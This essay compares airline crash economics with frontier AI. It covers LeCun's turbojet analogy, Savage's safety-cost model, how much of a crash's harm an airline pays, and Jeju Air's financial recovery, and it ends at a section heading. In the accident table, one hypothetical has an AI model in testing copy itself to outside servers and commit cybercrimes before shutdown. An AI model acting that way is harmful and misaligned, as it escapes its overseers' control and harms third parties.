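# Why market incentives favored safety in airlines but may not in frontier AI

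## How could a market make a technology safe?

Commercial aviation is statistically the safest mode of transport, as the economist Ian Savage notes in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, and airlines reached that record while trying to make a profit. Some people expect artificial intelligence to follow the same course. They argue that airlines prevented crashes out of self-interest, because they lose passengers and money after a crash. By the same reasoning, a company whose AI model people can't trust will lose customers, so it has a selfish reason to make the model safe whether or not a government requires it. The argument matters most for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few companies that build them.

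### The turbojet comparison

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a prominent version of the comparison at a press event in Paris in June 2023. He said that worrying about the safety of human-level AI was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, as Taylor reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023). Nobody had invented the turbojet yet, and engineers later made it extremely reliable. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from the same year, he credited that reliability to "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering". TIME's editors added in a note that the trial and error behind it killed thousands of passengers.

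LeCun gave a fuller account in March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He said that jet engines run at very high temperatures, sometimes for 20 hours at a stretch, though nobody discovered a general principle of turbojet safety. Engine makers such as General Electric don't have a separate safety group, he said, because "a better turbojet is also a safer turbojet". He thinks AI needs no special safety provisions either, because designers will make better systems safe by making them more useful and more controllable. In October 2026 he still had "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. The same month he told an audience in Seoul that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jets, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에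 반박*.

The comparison can support a claim about engineering or a claim about incentives, and people often conflate the two. The engineering claim is that complicated machines become safe as people repeatedly build them, find out how they fail and fix them. The incentive claim is that companies do this work because unsafe products don't sell. LeCun makes the engineering claim. He comes close to the incentive claim on the podcast, where he treats safety as part of a product's quality and mentions "all kinds of incentive" to make AI systems submissive to humans, but he doesn't say who loses money when a system fails, or how much. His account of aviation also includes a regulator. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, a 2023 conversation with the AI researcher Andrew Ng, he said that cars and aircraft became safer step by step and that "eventually, you have a regulatory agency"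 to check them. He favors regulating AI products but opposes regulating research.

Still, the engineering claim depends on something like the incentive claim, because engineers can refine a design for decades only if somebody pays them to, and somebody has to hold the product back while it remains dangerous. LeCun's answer in Paris was "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". He similarly wrote on Twitter that, at worst, nobody would find a safe design and so nobody would deploy the system. A commenter on the 2023 LessWrong post *transcript and brief response to twitter conversation* replied that the real disagreement was about how much warning people would get and how reliably institutions like Meta would stop. Stopping is expensive, so whether a company does it depends a good deal on what continuing would cost.

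(Aviation serves the other side of the debate as well. David Robinson, who had left OpenAI, urged the AI industry to copy the layers of safeguards in aviation and nuclear power, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* in October 2026. He treats those safeguards as something AI still lacks.)

### Three pressures on a firm

Suppose a firm cares about nothing except profit. It can still have three reasons to prevent accidents.

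Customers may leave an unsafe seller or refuse to pay it as much. They can do this after an accident or, in principle, before one if they can tell which seller is safer.

Courts may make a firm pay the people it harms. Under a negligence rule, the firm owes damages only if it was careless, while under strict liability it owes them even if it was careful. Many firms buy insurance against these damages, which replaces a rare, large bill with a regular premium. If the insurer monitors the firm and charges more for more risk, the firm still has a financial reason to be careful. Otherwise, the firm takes less care because the insurer bears the loss, a problem known as moral hazard.

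Regulators, much like courts, can make an accident or a violation more expensive by fining the firm. They can also set a minimum standard and forbid the firm to operate below it. Such a standard can bind even a firm that would lose nothing in an accident, if someone enforces it.

An externality is a cost that an activity puts on people who are neither its seller nor its buyer. Lost sales, damages, fines and insurance premiums can move the cost of an accident onto the firm responsible. The internalized share is the fraction of the accident's total harm that the firm ends up paying for in these ways.

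### Customers and bystanders

The share depends heavily on who gets hurt. Cristian Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sorts accidents by whether the victims are the firm's customers and by how large and frequent the harm is. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so insurance is not a neutral subject for him.) A product accident hurts the firm's own customers. A third-party accident, which he calls a non-product accident, hurts people who are neither the firm nor its customers. His examples, slightly shortened:

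| | Product accident | Third-party accident |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A power tool without certain safety features injures its user. A consumer follows an AI model's faulty advice and suffers minor harm. | A waste facility regularly leaks a little toxic material. An AI model reproduces a stranger's copyrighted work. |
| Over $100 million and rare | A manufacturing defect causes a fatal plane crash. One company's AI coding agent puts a bug into another company's core platform, and systems shut down widely. | A nuclear plant melts down, or an oil rig has a major spill. An AI model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. |

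Trout gives no aviation example of a third-party accident, but an obvious one is an airliner crashing into a town and hitting people who never bought a ticket. These victims are a small part of aviation's accident problem, since passengers and crew are on board for every crash.

Real cases don't always fit neatly into one column. The company that bought the coding agent is a customer of the AI firm, but the people stranded by the shutdown mostly aren't, so part of that accident belongs in the right column. The defective airliner is also less clear-cut than it looks, because the manufacturer sells to airlines, not to passengers.

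The distinction between product accidents and third-party accidents matters because customers will pay less for a product they know is dangerous, so the firm bears some of the expected harm before anything has gone wrong. Trout cites the legal scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who argue that this pressure can partly or even wholly replace liability for product accidents. Trout himself is more cautious. The less customers know about a product's safety, the further a firm's care tends to fall below the efficient level. A firm's reputation can make up for some of their ignorance, but it does so less well as competition increases. Customers exert little of this pressure over third-party accidents, so courts or regulators have to supply it.

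### What a profit-seeking airline would choose

Savage has a simple model of how much safety an airline buys. Let S be the safety level, here the probability that a flight ends without a crash, so that 1 − S is the probability of a crash. The airline's expected safety cost for a flight is

e(S) + (1 − S)D

The term e(S) is what the airline spends on prevention: better pilots, more training, enough rest for the crew, extra safety equipment, maintenance. It rises with S, and ever more steeply, since the last improvements cost the most. D is what a typical crash costs the airline. Savage counts the aircraft, staff injuries, legal compensation to passengers, cargo shippers and bystanders, higher insurance premiums later on, revenue from passengers who stay away, and dearer capital if investors sour on the stock. (Economists estimate the investors' loss from the abnormal return, the part of a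 share price's movement that the general market doesn't explain.)

More safety raises the prevention bill and lowers the expected crash bill, so the total is U-shaped. It is lowest where

e′(S) = D

A rational airline keeps spending on safety until another small improvement would cost as much as it saves in expected crash losses. Below that point, the airline could cut its total costs by becoming safer. This incentive doesn't depend on passengers being able to tell a careful airline from a sloppy one in advance. Even if none could, crashes would still be expensive, and the airline would still spend something to avoid them.

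To go above the minimum, an airline needs passengers who will pay extra for safety. Savage cites a 1978 study by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues that suggests they would want to. Commercial aviation drew the highest "dread" score of 30 common risks, well above handguns or motorcycles. In theory, some airlines should offer extra safety at higher fares while others offer less at lower fares, because firms that differ in quality can avoid a price war.

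Mainstream airlines rarely mention safety in their advertising, and statisticians usually can't tell the safety records of similar airlines apart. Savage attributes this mainly to passengers' lack of information. They can compare fares and legroom but not training or maintenance, and an airline can't charge for safety that nobody notices. Advertising safety may also backfire, since talk of crashes can put people off flying altogether. Because customers place trust in the industry as a whole, airlines have a shared reputation, and one airline's accident can hurt its rivals.

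If passengers could not tell airlines apart by safety at all, every airline would drop to the level of safety that minimizes its costs. Savage calls this a "race for the bottom" (more commonly, a "race to the bottom"), in which each firm cuts safety to keep up and all end up less safe than they would choose together. He doesn't think this happens among airlines in practice. One explanation he offers is that passengers recognize a notoriously bad carrier, even if they can't rank the ordinary ones.

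### The firm's loss and everyone's loss

D is the airline's own loss, while H is the total harm to everyone. The best safety level for society minimizes e(S) + (1 − S)H, which occurs where e′(S) = H. A firm acting in its own interest will choose this level if it bears the whole harm, because D then equals H. If D is smaller than H, the firm will spend too little on safety.

An example with invented numbers can show how much too early a firm stops spending on safety. Let p = 1 − S be the probability of an accident, and suppose that holding the risk at p costs $1,000/p, so that halving the risk always doubles the cost of prevention. Let the total harm H be $1 billion. A firm that loses D in an accident minimizes the sum of its prevention cost and expected loss, 1,000/p + Dp. The derivative with respect to p is −1,000/p² + D, which is zero at p = √(1,000/D).

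For society, $1 billion replaces D, and the answer is p = 0.001. For a firm that bears 1% of the harm, D is $10 million and the answer is p = 0.01, which is ten times the risk.

| Internalized share | Accident probability the firm chooses | Prevention spending | Expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | $1,000,000 | $1 million |
| 25% | 0.002 | $500,000 | $2 million |
| 1% | 0.01 | $100,000 | $10 million |
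| 0.01% | 0.1 | $10,000 | $100 million |

The firm in the third row saves $900,000 by spending only $100,000 on safety, but this raises expected harm by $9 million, nearly all of it to other people. The firm isn't reckless in any ordinary sense, because $100,000 is the correct amount for it to spend given what it stands to lose.

In this model, a firm's risk equals the ideal risk divided by the square root of the share of harm it bears. The square root comes from the assumed cost curve. If prevention cost grew with 1/p² instead, a firm bearing 1% of the harm would run about 4.6 times the ideal risk. If each tenfold cut in risk cost the same fixed sum, it would run 100 times the ideal risk. The more slowly costs rise as risk falls, the further such a firm exceeds the ideal risk. Nobody knows which curve applies to frontier AI, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

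The same arithmetic shows that the engineering claim and the incentive claim can both be true. Decades of refinement lower e(S), the cost of a given level of safety. Suppose engineers cut that cost a hundredfold, from $1,000/p to $10/p. The firm that bears 1% of the harm now chooses p = 0.001, which was the best choice for society under the old technology. So LeCun could be right that products get steadily safer. But the best choice for society has also fallen, to 0.0001. The firm still runs ten times that risk because better engineering doesn't close the gap between D and H.

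Savage himself warns against taking the production of safety too literally. Airlines don't know their own cost curves. They can choose their training, equipment and number of layers of defense, but accidents happen when flaws in several layers line up, so the resulting level of safety is somewhat unpredictable. An AI company probably faces more uncertainty. LeCun told TIME in 2023 that nobody yet had a good design for a superintelligent system, and it is hard to estimate the cost of making a machine safe before there is a design for it.

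### When the pressure works

For D to come anywhere near H, quite a lot has to go right:

- People can see the harm. Customers don't leave, and victims don't sue, over an injury that nobody has noticed.
- Someone can trace it to the firm. If victims manage to prove the cause in only one case out of four, the damages the firm should expect fall to a quarter, and in the example above the risk doubles.
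- It comes soon. An airline pays for prevention now and for crashes at some unknown later date, and Savage points out that even a very careless one may go several years without a visibly worse record. Discounting makes this worse. At 10% a year, a loss ten years away counts for about 39% of its size.
- It happens repeatedly. Customers and insurers need a record to judge by, and Trout adds that frequent accidents leave less room for overconfidence. The engineering claim depends on this condition too, since refinement needs failures that people survive and learn from.
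- It falls on customers, who can take their money elsewhere.
- It is small enough to pay for. A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court could award, and then the threat of those damages doesn't fully deter it. A firm with $50 million facing a $1 billion claim has at most 5% of the harm at stake in its current assets.

These conditions are matters of degree, and some can substitute for others. For example, strict liability can protect bystanders as well as customers, but only if the harm can be traced to the firm and the firm is solvent. A regulator can act before any harm has happened, so most of the conditions don't have to hold, but it has to know what to require.

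An airliner crash meets most of the conditions for market pressure to improve safety. It is public and sudden, the airline's name is on the aircraft, and most of the people killed are customers. But a single airline crashes too rarely for passengers to learn much from its record.

### Are airliners a fair sample?

A more basic objection to reasoning from aviation is survivorship bias. Airliners are cited as a comforting precedent because they became safe. LeCun's other examples on the podcast, electricity and trains, have the same problem, since they frightened people and the fears look silly now. But the fears about passenger airships were justified, and some food additives turned out to cause cancer. Anyone who draws lessons only from technologies that turned out well will conclude that technologies turn out well. To apply that conclusion to AI, one would already have to know that AI will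 turn out well.

This seems correct as an objection to counting past successes. One reply is that the failures also support the incentive claim. Passengers and investors gave up on airships, as they should with a dangerous product, which fits LeCun's view that people don't keep building what they know to be unsafe. This reply works for airships because the accidents were spectacular and the victims included paying passengers, but it works badly for leaded gasoline, which stayed on sale for decades while its harm built up slowly in everyone who breathed the exhaust.

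The best reply is that aviation can be useful as a single case, without a count of other cases, if it shows a mechanism at work. A mechanism can carry over to a new industry regardless of how the example was chosen. A bridge that stands is good evidence about its design, even though nobody studies the bridges that were never built. But anyone who makes this reply has to show that crashes cost airlines enough to explain the care they took, and that AI companies would face comparable losses.

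## What does a fatal crash cost an airline?

Insurers and the airline share D, the airline's loss from a crash in Savage's model. Insurers cover most of the cost of the wrecked aircraft and the compensation for victims. The airline loses revenue because passengers leave or because it cuts fares to keep them. Since the 1980s economists have measured the lost traffic and the fall in the share price, and the losses are generally smaller than you would expect from the headlines after a crash.

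### Do passengers stay away?

The standard study is Borenstein and Zimmerman's *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988). Using US data from 1960 to 1985, they compared an airline's demand after a crash with an estimate of what it would have been without one. In 1978, the US government began to deregulate the industry, letting airlines set their own fares and choose their own routes. They found that crashes had little or no effect on demand before deregulation, and they found only a weak indication of an effect afterward.

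Savage summarizes the same study in firmer terms, writing that crashes temporarily reduce demand by about 10–15% of one month's traffic. The two descriptions are compatible because a loss of that size is only about 1% of a year's traffic, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. The best guess at the loss is 10–15% of a month's traffic, and "weak" describes how confident anyone can be that the loss isn't zero. Savage also gives one figure for the whole period, though the effect shows up mainly in the later years.

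Savage notes that an airline may cut its fares after a crash, in which case studies of passenger numbers understate what the crash cost. But fare cuts can't explain why demand hardly changed after crashes before 1978, because airlines couldn't freely cut fares then. Perhaps passengers had fewer airlines to switch to. Deregulation gave passengers more choice, but it also let airlines cut fares to win them back, so a crash after 1978 could have reduced revenue more than it reduced traffic.

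Passengers in Taiwan reacted more strongly. Savage reports that Wong and Yeh studied crashes there from 1981 to 1999 and found that the airline lost about 22% of its monthly demand for two and a half months on average. This adds up to about 55% of one month's traffic, but still less than 5% of a year's. The loss is roughly four times the American one, though Savage calls the two results similar. Demand for other airlines also fell temporarily, by 5%, so some people stopped flying instead of switching to a rival.

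China Airlines, the largest Taiwanese carrier, fits this pattern. After one of its Airbus A300s crashed at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, its load factor (the share of seats filled) dropped from 73% to 67% for eight months, according to an analyst Hannon quoted in FlightGlobal. If the number of seats stayed the same, the airline lost about two-thirds of a month's traffic over that period. After another fatal crash in February 1998, it discounted transpacific tickets by 20–30% and shelved most of the new routes it had planned for the summer. Its traffic had already dropped sharply before the second crash, so the crash wasn't the only reason for the discounts and shelved routes. Still, a second disaster in four years might make an airline "notorious" in Savage's sense.

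Malaysia Airlines lost two aircraft within months of each other in 2014. One disappeared, and the other was shot down over Ukraine. Corbet (2020) found that the airline's share price fell immediately and substantially and that traffic dropped quickly, especially in Asian markets. The airline cut fares further after each disaster to slow the loss of passengers. A missile strike is weak evidence about an airline's maintenance or training, so at least some of the passengers who left were probably reacting to the airline's name rather than to evidence of carelessness.

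Southwest's loss after a 2018 accident is probably the largest that an airline has attributed to a single death. An engine exploded in flight, and debris penetrated the fuselage and killed a passenger. Southwest estimated that the accident cost it $100 million in passenger revenue, as the statistician Arnold Barnett recounts in INFORMS's *When Boeing's 737 MAX Returns to the Skies* (2020). Southwest took in about $22 billion that year, so the loss was about 5% of one month's revenue. That is below the American average, which comes from crashes that usually killed many more people.

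### Do passengers avoid the aircraft?

Passengers can also blame the aircraft, and they would put pressure on its manufacturer if they refused to fly on that model. The best-known test of whether they do is the McDonnell Douglas DC-10. One crashed on takeoff in Chicago in 1979, killing all 271 people on board, and the US government then grounded the model for more than a month.

Barnett's *After the Crash* used market-share data from the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, to estimate how many passengers had moved to other kinds of aircraft. The study corrected for other factors that could shift passengers between aircraft. It found no detectable resistance to flying the DC-10 less than a year after the crash. Barnett later said the recovery had happened within six months. Another DC-10 crashed in Iowa in July 1989 after a mechanical failure, and resistance to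 the model had practically disappeared by the end of that year.

Passengers often tell pollsters that they will avoid an aircraft or airline after a crash or scandal. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. In a December 2019 Bank of America poll, only 20% of Americans who had heard of the controversy said they would readily board the aircraft once it returned to service. Boeing's own surveys implied that over 40% of potential travelers planned to avoid it. Barnett compares these answers with the reaction to a 2017 incident in which a bloodied dentist was dragged off a United Airlines flight. Among people who knew of the incident, 79% said they would choose American and 21% said they would choose United. Some 44% of respondents said they would pay 30% more for a flight with a stop on another airline rather than fly United nonstop. But the boycott was too small to detect, and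 United's traffic and profits rose.

Zhang (2020), in *A statistical analysis of the potential impact of Boeing 737 MAX crashes*, a master's thesis that Barnett supervised at MIT, examined American Airlines and Air Canada booking data on two routes. Zhang found no statistically significant avoidance of the MAX in bookings on the targeted flights, total daily bookings or each flight's share of bookings. The test was limited because Zhang finished it while the aircraft was still grounded, and a study of two routes could easily miss a modest effect. Some passengers may also not have checked which aircraft they were booking.

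Barnett expected the MAX to fly full soon after its return, partly because fares adjust. If people avoid MAX flights, airlines' pricing algorithms lower fares on those flights and raise them on the alternatives until enough people choose the MAX. After an uneventful flight, those passengers have less reason to avoid the next one. In that case, the airline fills its seats but still loses money because fares are lower.

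Barnett also explains why passengers sometimes stay away for a long time. US air traffic was 19% lower in November 2001 than a year earlier, and in August 2002 it was still about 13% below its earlier trend. After the September 11 attacks, people could reasonably fear another attack at any time. They had less reason to fear another crash in an aircraft that experts had grounded, examined and approved. If Barnett is right, this approval limits the manufacturer's losses because passengers let the experts judge for them.

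### Jeju Air

A Jeju Air flight from Bangkok crashed at Muan, South Korea, on December 29, 2024, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. The low-cost carrier has since published enough figures to show how the financial losses from such a crash grow and then shrink.

By 1 p.m. the next day, passengers had canceled about 68,000 reservations, split almost evenly between domestic and international flights, according to The Korea Times' *Jeju Air passengers cancel flight tickets en masse following deadly crash*. This was about 6% of the passengers the airline carried in an average month. A week after the crash, Jeju Air's passenger numbers were down 26.8%, and those of the major low-cost carriers as a group, including Jeju Air, were down 8.7%, according to The Korea Times' *Fear of flying grows after 2 air accidents in a month* (2025). If Jeju Air carried about a quarter of the group's passengers,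 its rivals lost around 3%, a little less than rivals did in Taiwan. Some travelers said they would pay more to fly with a full-service airline, which they believed was safer.

Jeju Air then cut its schedule to make its operations more stable. It fell to third place among Korean low-cost carriers in January 2025 but was first again by February, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Too Scared to Fly" Mass Cancellations... Jeju Air Reclaims No.1 Spot*. It had lowered its fares to fill the remaining flights, and rumors of cheap tickets drew so many people to its app that the app was temporarily hard to use.

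(The same figures suggest some caution about reading monthly traffic as a judgment on safety. An Air Busan aircraft caught fire on the ground in late January, and everyone got out alive. Investigators initially suspected something in a passenger's hand luggage, possibly a portable battery. In February Air Busan carried 26.3% fewer passengers than in January, while Jeju Air's numbers hardly changed.)

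In the first quarter of 2025, Jeju Air operated 14.6% fewer flights than a year earlier. Its revenue fell by 30.8%, and an operating profit of 78.9 billion won became an operating loss of 32.6 billion, according to Aviation News' *Jeju Air swings to loss after difficult first quarter* (2025). Fewer flights account for part of the lost revenue but clearly not for all of it. The next quarter's results, from Aviation News' *Jeju Air reports a 26.3% drop in second-quarter revenue* (2025), and those for the whole year, from Bizhankook's *Jeju Air Returns to Profit in Q4* (2026), show where the rest came from:

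| Change from a year earlier | April–June 2025 | All of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | −10.1% | −6.6% |
| Passengers | −10.6% | −8.3% |
| Passengers per flight | −0.6% | −1.9% |
| Revenue per passenger | −17.6% | −11.0% |
| Total revenue | −26.3% | −18.4% |

By spring, the aircraft that Jeju Air still flew carried almost as many people as before, but the airline earned far less from each passenger. Passengers had come back partly because it charged them less, so the recovery in passengers per flight doesn't show that customers had forgiven the airline within six months. The crash did not cause all of the fall in fares. Korean low-cost carriers were also competing harder with one another, and analysts expected fares on short routes to keep falling.

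The figures also give a rough range for lost demand. Jeju Air carried 1.11 million fewer passengers in 2025 than in 2024, almost exactly one month's traffic. At 2024's number of passengers per flight, the flights it cut would have carried about 880,000 of them. That leaves about 230,000 that the cuts don't explain, or a fifth of a month's traffic. This lower figure understates the lost demand if Jeju Air cut some flights because it expected few bookings, and the full drop overstates it if the airline would have filled those flights. The Taiwanese estimate of 55% is in the middle of this range, and the American estimate is just below the range.

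Whether flights were cut because customers stopped booking or because managers chose to fly less doesn't much affect the estimate of D. If an airline cancels a flight to give its mechanics more time, that is also a cost of the crash. But the claim that customers discipline unsafe airlines is weaker if the airline itself withdrew most of the seats.

Over the year, Jeju Air went from an operating profit of 79.9 billion won to a loss of 110.9 billion, a decline of 190.8 billion won, or about $134 million. The airline hired more maintenance engineers, pilots and flight operation managers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Jeju Air Posts 32.6 Billion KRW Operating Loss in Q1*. It also pays for fuel, maintenance and aircraft leases in dollars, and in the first quarter a dollar cost 9% more won than a year before. It bought six new Boeing 737s during the year. The crash therefore explains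 only part of the $134 million decline, though nobody has published a breakdown.

Shareholders still lost heavily in 2025, when the company's net loss of 143.6 billion won equaled 44% of its equity at the time of the crash. A crash can threaten an airline's survival even if the airline pays for only a small part of the harm.

Jeju Air's customers returned in 2026. In the first quarter it carried 24.2% more passengers than a year earlier on only 10.1% more flights, and it filled 91.9% of its seats, compared with an average of 88.8% for Korean airlines, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"3.31 Million Passengers in Q1" Jeju Air Leads LCCs in Passenger Numbers*. Its operating profit for the quarter was 64.4 billion won (Star News Korea, 2026). In the second quarter, revenue was about 3% higher than in the same quarter before the crash. The airline still lost 52.4 billion won, which it blamed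 on the weak won and on higher oil prices caused by war in the Middle East, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Jeju Air Turns Profitable in First Half*.

Jeju Air carried over 10 million passengers in the first nine months of 2026, according to 이데일리's *제주항공, 올해 탑승객 1000만명 돌파…평균 탑승률 91%* (2026). It made an operating profit of 54.9 billion won in the third quarter, after a loss of 59.9 billion a year earlier (김, 2026, *제주항공, 3분기 영업익 549억원…흑자전환 성공*). In *제주항공, 깜짝 흑자에 결손금까지 털었다···증권가 기대감↑*, 홍 (2026) attributes the profit to higher international fares and fuller aircraft. Jeju Air apparently no longer needed to discount its fares because of the crash.

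Jeju Air's sales returned to their old level less than two years after one of South Korea's worst air disasters. *제주항공, 3분기 영업익 549억···1년 만에 흑자 전환* (권, 2026) reports revenue of 1.4295 trillion won for January to September 2026. Revenue in the same months of 2024, before the crash, was 1.4273 trillion won, according to The Asia Business Daily. Operating profit hadn't fully recovered, at 66.9 billion won compared with 105.1 billion in 2024.

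The people who run an airline also risk criminal prosecution after a fatal crash. In May 2025, families of the Jeju Air crash victims filed a criminal complaint against 15 people, including the airline's chief executive and the transport minister. Police had already barred the chief executive from leaving the country. Managers may fear prison more than a bad quarter, and traffic figures and accounts don't measure that fear.

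### Air India

The financial effect of Air India's crash on June 12, 2025 is harder to trace. A Boeing 787 bound for London hit a medical complex just after takeoff from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 people on the ground. Eight days later, the president of the Indian Association of Tour Operators estimated that the airline's bookings had fallen by around 20% on both domestic and international routes and its average fares by 8–15%, the Deccan Herald reported.

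That commonly cited 20% doesn't match his own breakdown. In The Bangladesh Monitor's *Air India fares fall as bookings decline*, he puts the fall at 18–22% for international bookings and only 10–12% for domestic ones. He called the decline temporary. Air India didn't comment, so the numbers are a trade association's estimate from the first week, not a count of passengers.

Airlines in India together carried 2.94% fewer domestic passengers in July 2025 than a year earlier, according to Outlook Business' *Domestic Air Traffic Declines 2.94% to 1.26 Cr in July* (2025). This is consistent with people flying less because of the crash, but a drop that small has many possible causes.

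Air India lost about $2.8 billion in the financial year 2025–26, its largest loss since the Tata Group bought it in 2022 (Business Today, 2026). The year before, it lost $415 million, or $1.13 billion including its budget airline (Profit, 2026). Singapore Airlines, which owns a stake in Air India, blamed supply shortages, closed airspace, limits on flights to the Middle East and expensive fuel. The crash may have added hundreds of millions of dollars to the loss or very little, so the increase is weak evidence that crashes ruin airlines.

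### Who pays the victims?

The Montreal Convention, a 1999 treaty, governs what an airline owes when a passenger dies on an international flight between most countries. It divides liability into two tiers.

In the first tier, the airline is strictly liable for proven losses of up to 151,880 special drawing rights per passenger, which is roughly $200,000. (A special drawing right is a unit that the International Monetary Fund bases on several major currencies.) It owes less only if the passenger's own conduct contributed to the harm. The limit was 128,821 until December 28, 2024, the day before the Jeju Air crash.

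The second tier covers losses above that limit and has no ceiling. The airline can avoid liability for these losses if it proves that it wasn't negligent or that someone else alone caused the harm. This reverses the usual burden of proof, so a family doesn't have to show what went wrong in the cockpit or the maintenance hangar, which would be very difficult.

Suppose a family can prove losses of $1.5 million. The airline owes the first $200,000 regardless of fault, and the other $1.3 million unless it can prove it wasn't at fault. The Convention doesn't allow punitive damages, so a court can't make an especially reckless airline pay more as punishment. The airline can try to recover what it has paid from others who share the blame, such as a manufacturer.

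The Convention's rules are strict by the standards of accident law, but they protect only passengers. Claims by the families of the 19 people who died on the ground in Ahmedabad depend on national law. Even when a passenger dies, compensation reflects what the relatives lost, such as income and support, rather than the value of the life itself. An airline can therefore pay every valid claim in full and still cover much less than the harm it caused.

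The Convention requires governments to make their airlines carry adequate liability insurance, and airlines usually insure the aircraft as well. Borenstein and Zimmerman write that insurance covers most of the direct costs of an accident but that airlines can't insure against lost demand. The main cost that the airline bears itself is therefore the business it loses when passengers stay away.

Insurance premiums gave an airline little reason to be careful, according to *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage, 1990), because they usually depended on the whole industry's safety record rather than the individual airline's. If a crash cost insurers $300 million and they recovered it by raising every airline's premium in proportion to its number of flights, an airline with 2% of the flights would pay $6 million, whether or not the crash was its own. The other airlines would pay the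 remaining $294 million, so careful airlines would subsidize a careless one, which is an example of moral hazard. The claim about premiums dates from 1990, though, and insurers may have since become better at distinguishing safe airlines from unsafe ones.

### What investors lose

An airline's share price should in principle reflect everything investors expect a crash to cost the company, so it is a convenient check on estimates of the separate costs. The usual method is to multiply the abnormal return around the date of the crash by the company's market value.

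Borenstein and Zimmerman found that airlines' shares fell after accidents. The fall was statistically significant but quite small next to the accident's total social cost. According to Moses and Savage, the fall in share value averaged $4.5 million, while the temporary loss of demand cost an average-sized jet airline about $40 million. In a 1992 survey, the economist Nancy Rose put the fall in share value at $12 million and the loss of demand at over $100 million in 1990 dollars, which is about the same ratio.

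Investors lost only about a ninth as much as the airline lost in revenue, which is odd. An airline can trim its schedule and burn less fuel when passengers stay away, but that probably doesn't save eight-ninths of the fare. The estimate of lost demand was uncertain, so perhaps the true loss was smaller. Investors may also have expected the airline to make up some of the loss elsewhere. In any case, the stock market provides no evidence of a large cost missing from the traffic figures.

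Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, disagree about the size of the reaction. They found large movements in airline stocks after accidents, but they attribute them to investors who use these stocks for short-term trading. On their account, the movements don't give managers a direct reason to improve safety. A price that drops on the day of a crash and then recovers costs a long-term shareholder little. (Savage, who cites several of these studies, also describes the long-term effect on stock prices as seemingly limited.)

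An incentive to be careful works better if investors punish only the airlines that were careless. Some evidence suggests that they do. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney, in *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989), found that an airline's shares fell significantly after crashes that were its fault but not after other crashes.

Rivals' share prices after a crash help show whether frightened passengers switch airlines or stay at home. *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (Bosch, Eckard and Singal, 1998) compared rivals by how many routes they shared with the airline that crashed. A rival on the same routes can pick up that airline's customers, while a rival elsewhere gains little and may lose business if the crash makes people afraid to fly with any airline. The paper found signs of both effects. Rivals with more overlapping routes did better, which suggests switching, and those with little overlap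 tended to lose value, which suggests a wider fear of flying.

An airline has a stronger incentive to be safer than its rivals if passengers switch to them after a crash. The spillover to other airlines gives them a reason to care about one another's safety and perhaps to support common standards, but it also means competitors bear part of the expected loss when an airline cuts corners on safety.

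Manufacturers seem to lose more than airlines. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, studied fatal crashes that raised doubts about the aircraft's structural integrity and found they cost the manufacturer's shareholders $21.3 million on average. He concluded that regulation and lawsuits couldn't account for the whole loss, so market forces played some role. Rose later warned that the 1979 DC-10 disaster may skew this average.

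It makes sense that a manufacturer would lose more than an airline. A pilot's mistake on one flight is weak evidence about the next, but a structural flaw may exist in every aircraft of the same model. A manufacturer's customers are airlines, which employ engineers, spend tens of millions of dollars on each aircraft and can negotiate over a defect. Passengers had mostly stopped avoiding the DC-10 within months, but an airline choosing a fleet for the next 20 years has better information than passengers do and more reason to use it.

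### How much of the harm does the airline pay for?

These figures are enough for a rough estimate of the internalized share for the Jeju Air crash, as long as the assumptions are clear.

If each of the 179 deaths counts as a loss of $5 million and the aircraft was worth $30 million, the harm totals $925 million. The US Department of Transportation uses a value of about $13 million to judge whether preventing a death is worth the expense, and that value raises the total to about $2.4 billion. Both totals leave out the survivors' injuries, the emergency response and the fear that kept other airlines' customers at home.

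The airline's operating result worsened by $134 million in 2025. If half of that decline was due to the crash and the rest to the weak won, competition and new aircraft, the crash cost the airline itself $67 million. This estimate excludes any loss after 2025 because revenue was back to its old level by 2026.

Suppose that compensation averages $1 million for each of the 179 deaths, and that insurers pay this along with $30 million for the aircraft. Whether the airline bears this $209 million depends on how insurers set premiums. If premiums reflect the risk of the industry as a whole, the airline bears almost none of it. If an airline that is twice as dangerous pays twice as much, it effectively bears all of it in advance through its premiums.

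| What the airline bears | Share of harm at $5 million per death | Share of harm at $13 million per death |
|---|---|---|
| Half the fall in its operating result ($67 million) | 7% | 3% |
| The whole fall ($134 million) | 14% | 6% |
| Half the fall, plus compensation and the aircraft ($276 million) | 30% | 12% |

The 3% to 30% range depends more on the assumption about insurance than on the one about lost business. The American share-price figures suggest the share is in the lower part of that range. If a typical crash in that sample killed 100 people and each death counts as $2.5 million in 1990 dollars, Rose's $12 million is about 5% of the harm. If it killed 50, the share is about 10%.

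In the earlier example, halving the risk doubles the cost of prevention. Under that assumption, an airline that bears 30% of the harm would run almost twice the ideal risk, one that bears 7% almost four times, and one that bears 3% almost six times. So an airline has a financial reason to avoid crashes, but on these numbers it would spend much less on safety than is best for everyone.

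## Did markets or regulators make flying safe?

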